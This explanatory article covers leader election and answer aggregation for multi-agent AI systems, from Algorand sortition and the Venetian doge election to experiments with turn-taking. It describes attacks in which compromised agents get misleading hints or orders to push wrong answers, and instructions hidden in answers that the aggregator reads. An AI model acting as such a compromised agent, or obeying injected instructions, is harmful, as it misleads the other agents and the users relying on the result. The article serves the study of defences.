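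Suppose each agent flips a coin and the group's result is heads if the number of heads is odd. A single cheat that speaks last can then choose the result. Using whichever side comes up more often is safer. In a group of n, this can withstand on the order of √n cheats, because the honest flips usually produce a lead that fewer cheats than that can't overturn. But in a group of 101, five cheats that speak last can still get the side they want about 70% of the time.

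No procedure in this model can withstand cheats that make up half the group because, as Dodis explains, however you divide the members into two camps, either the first can always force tails or the second can always force heads. When cheats make up less than half, some procedures give a fixed chance that the leader is honest, however large the group is, although that chance may be small. These procedures need very few rounds. The number grows with the iterated logarithm, which is how many times you must take the logarithm of the group's size to get down to 1. For 65,536 members, that is only 4. *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues, 2025) proves that no procedure can use much fewer rounds when each member sends one bit per round.

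### Lotteries that keep the winner secret

Cryptography makes much stronger lotteries possible. Algorand is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. *Algorand* (2016) describes how its computers draw lots in private:

1. Each round produces a public number, the seed, which attackers can't control.
2. Each computer signs the seed with its private key and hashes the signature, which gives a number that looks random.
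3. If the number meets a set condition, the computer has a role in the next step. It can prove this by publishing the signature, which anyone can check.

Only the computer itself can calculate its number, so attackers don't know whom to corrupt. According to *Blockchain Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019), even the computer can't know its role until the previous round ends, because it needs the seed. By the time it reveals its role, it has already sent its message, so it is too late to corrupt it. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) points out that different computers also take over at every step.

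Private draws are a poor way to pick exactly one leader. If seven agents draw separately, each with a one-in-seven chance of winning, there is a 34% chance that none of them wins, and sometimes several win. *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) notes that Algorand instead draws a small group to propose blocks and a larger committee to choose between them.

In Algorand, a computer's chance of being selected depends on how much money its account holds. *Dandelion* (2021) shows that an attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting its money between many accounts. The same method would stop supplier B from winning by registering more agents, but would give the richest owner the most influence.

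For AI agents, the company could first publish all the answers. The agent that wins the private draw would then write the decision and publish it with its proof. This protects the aggregator from an attacker who wants to bribe its owner or break into its machine. It doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the answers, because whichever agent wins will read them.

### Consecutive bad leaders

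Some agreement protocols change leaders every round but don't let the leader decide alone. Jo and Park describe a multi-agent system that works this way, modeled on the HotStuff protocol. The other agents compare the leader's proposal with their own answers and vote on it. If it fails to get two thirds of the vote, the next leader makes a new proposal. A bad leader therefore needs votes from honest agents to get a wrong answer accepted.

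Wasted rounds use more computation with language models than with ordinary software, because every new proposal takes further model calls. With two Byzantine agents out of seven and a random leader each round, it takes 1.4 rounds on average to get an honest leader, and the chance that the first three leaders are all Byzantine is 2.3%. If the company shuffles the agents once and lets each lead in turn, at most two Byzantine agents can lead in a row, but an attacker that sees the list knows whom to target next. Secretly drawing a new leader each round from the agents that have not yet led would avoid both problems.

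Jo and Park also describe a system in which the first evaluator to produce a valid record of its assessments becomes the leader. Speed, rather than chance, determines the leader, so an owner with faster machines could probably lead more often than its share of the agents would justify.

### How Venice elected its doge

From 1268 to 1797, the Republic of Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating between drawing lots and voting. The electorate was the Great Council, which had about 480 members in 1268. No two members of one family could serve in the same group of electors.

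| Step | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Vote, 7 of 9 must approve | 40 new electors |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
| 5 | Vote, 9 of 12 must approve | 25 new electors |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Vote, 7 of 9 must approve | 45 new electors |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Vote, 9 of 11 must approve | 41 new electors |
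| 10 | Vote, 25 of 41 must approve | The doge |

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyzed this as a way for computers to choose a leader. They worried that because many computers share the same security flaws, an attacker might corrupt more than half of them at once and be sure of winning a majority vote. Their model assumes two factions. A faction with enough votes fills the next group with its own members, and if neither has enough, they share the places in proportion to their numbers.

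The table uses their formula for large electorates to compare the Venetian election with other procedures. It shows how often an attacker's candidate wins if everyone else supports one rival.

| Attacker's share of voters | One random ballot | Venetian election | Random committee of 15 | Vote of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 33% | 21% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 79% | 100% |

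With two candidates, a procedure that treats both alike can't do well in every case. If a faction with 40% of the voters wins a third of the time, the opposing 60% must lose a third of the time, even if the 60% are the honest ones. Venice's procedure made sense for a republic that wanted to give large minorities a chance. A company that expects an attacker to control a fifth of its agents would do better with a simple committee.

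The many rounds don't help against such an attacker either. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each additional pair of rounds raised the minority's chances, though by less each time. They designed a version with seven rounds that gives almost the same results. They suspect that the Venetians valued the long ritual partly because it showed everyone that the electors took the task seriously.

Mowbray and Gollmann consider the draw the easiest target. From 1328, a particular official prayed at St Mark's Basilica on election day and picked the first boy he saw afterwards to draw the lots. A faction could have trained a boy to cheat and placed him where the official would see him first. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest choosing the place at the last minute and involving several officials. The modern equivalent is to combine random numbers from several independent sources, so that the draw stays random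 if at least one source is honest.

Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, reports that the Venetians also kept the electors in isolation once everyone knew who they were, to prevent fraud and bribery. A company can similarly cut the chosen aggregator off from outside messages until it has decided.

But adding a lottery doesn't make a procedure fair. In 1528, Genoa adopted its own mixture of votes, nominations and lots, which was meant to give 28 groups of families equal representation. Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the procedure with data on the city's nobility and found it heavily biased.

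### Taking turns on one answer

Rotation can also happen within a single answer. In the main experiment in *The Consensus Trap*, five agents take turns writing one response. Each agent reads the unfinished text and adds up to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The group writes five responses this way and votes on their final answers. In the hotel example, an honest agent could point out the room shortage halfway through, and the agents after it, including the compromised ones, would have to continue from text that includes the warning.

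The researchers tested five open-weight models on mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects. The compromised agents again received only a confident hint. When three or four of the five agents were compromised, turn-taking was 25.1 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary vote. When one or two were compromised, the difference was 0.1 points. On algebra problems with three compromised agents, turn-taking raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 11.1% to 68.5%, while Qwen3-30B, which mostly ignored the hint, stayed at 77.3%.

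The paper also gives a condition under which the shared text should improve. Let R be the smallest average improvement that an honest turn makes, and D the largest average damage that a compromised turn does. If ρ is the share of compromised agents, the text gets better on average over a full cycle when

ρ < R / (R + D)

With three compromised agents out of five, 2R must be greater than 3D. A minority of honest agents can therefore win if one correction outweighs more than one false statement. This is more plausible for a corrected equation than for a claim that nobody else can look up.

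To test this in practice, the researchers used 32 algebra problems and measured after each turn how strongly a copy of the model without the hint favored the right answer over the attacker's. In an average cycle, the two honest turns raised this measure by 0.70 and the three compromised turns lowered it by 0.14, but the measure improved in only 57% of cycles. The 0.70 and 0.14 are averages, whereas R and D describe the worst cases, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the condition held.

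Turn-taking also beat a two-round debate, by 21.1 points when most agents were compromised and by 5.3 points when a minority were, although the debate could use twice as much text. Using turn-taking for the second round of the debate improved its accuracy by 14.8 points when most agents were compromised and made almost no difference otherwise. This is probably because agents in a debate see one another's arguments only after everyone has finished a full answer. In one speed test, turn-taking took about 10% longer than voting.

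The results were less favorable when the compromised agents were directly ordered to choose the wrong answer. Turn-taking still scored an average of 19 points higher than voting with a compromised majority, but it scored 6.5 points lower with a compromised minority, and 10.8 points lower when exactly two of the five agents were compromised. A minority that would lose a vote can do more harm when it writes part of every answer. On these averages, turn-taking does better than voting overall only if more than about a quarter of attacks involve a majority of the agents. The paper recommends ordinary voting as the default where a compromised majority is unlikely.

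The attackers in these tests followed a fixed instruction, and the agents could check the answer to every question. A cleverer attacker could write false corrections, such as a claim that the hotel has just opened another wing. The researchers leave adaptive attacks and open-ended tasks to future work.

The experiment also doesn't test random rotation, because the agents took turns in a fixed cycle and no single agent made the final decision. The defense Wolf's team borrowed from Venice doesn't involve a lottery either, since it tries every possible selection of answers. The single responses drawn from Llama 4 Scout come closer to such a test, but the researchers calculated that result from saved answers, and no attacker was trying to predict or influence the draw. A direct test would let an attacker choose which agents to corrupt, then compare a permanent aggregator with one the company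 draws in secret for each question.
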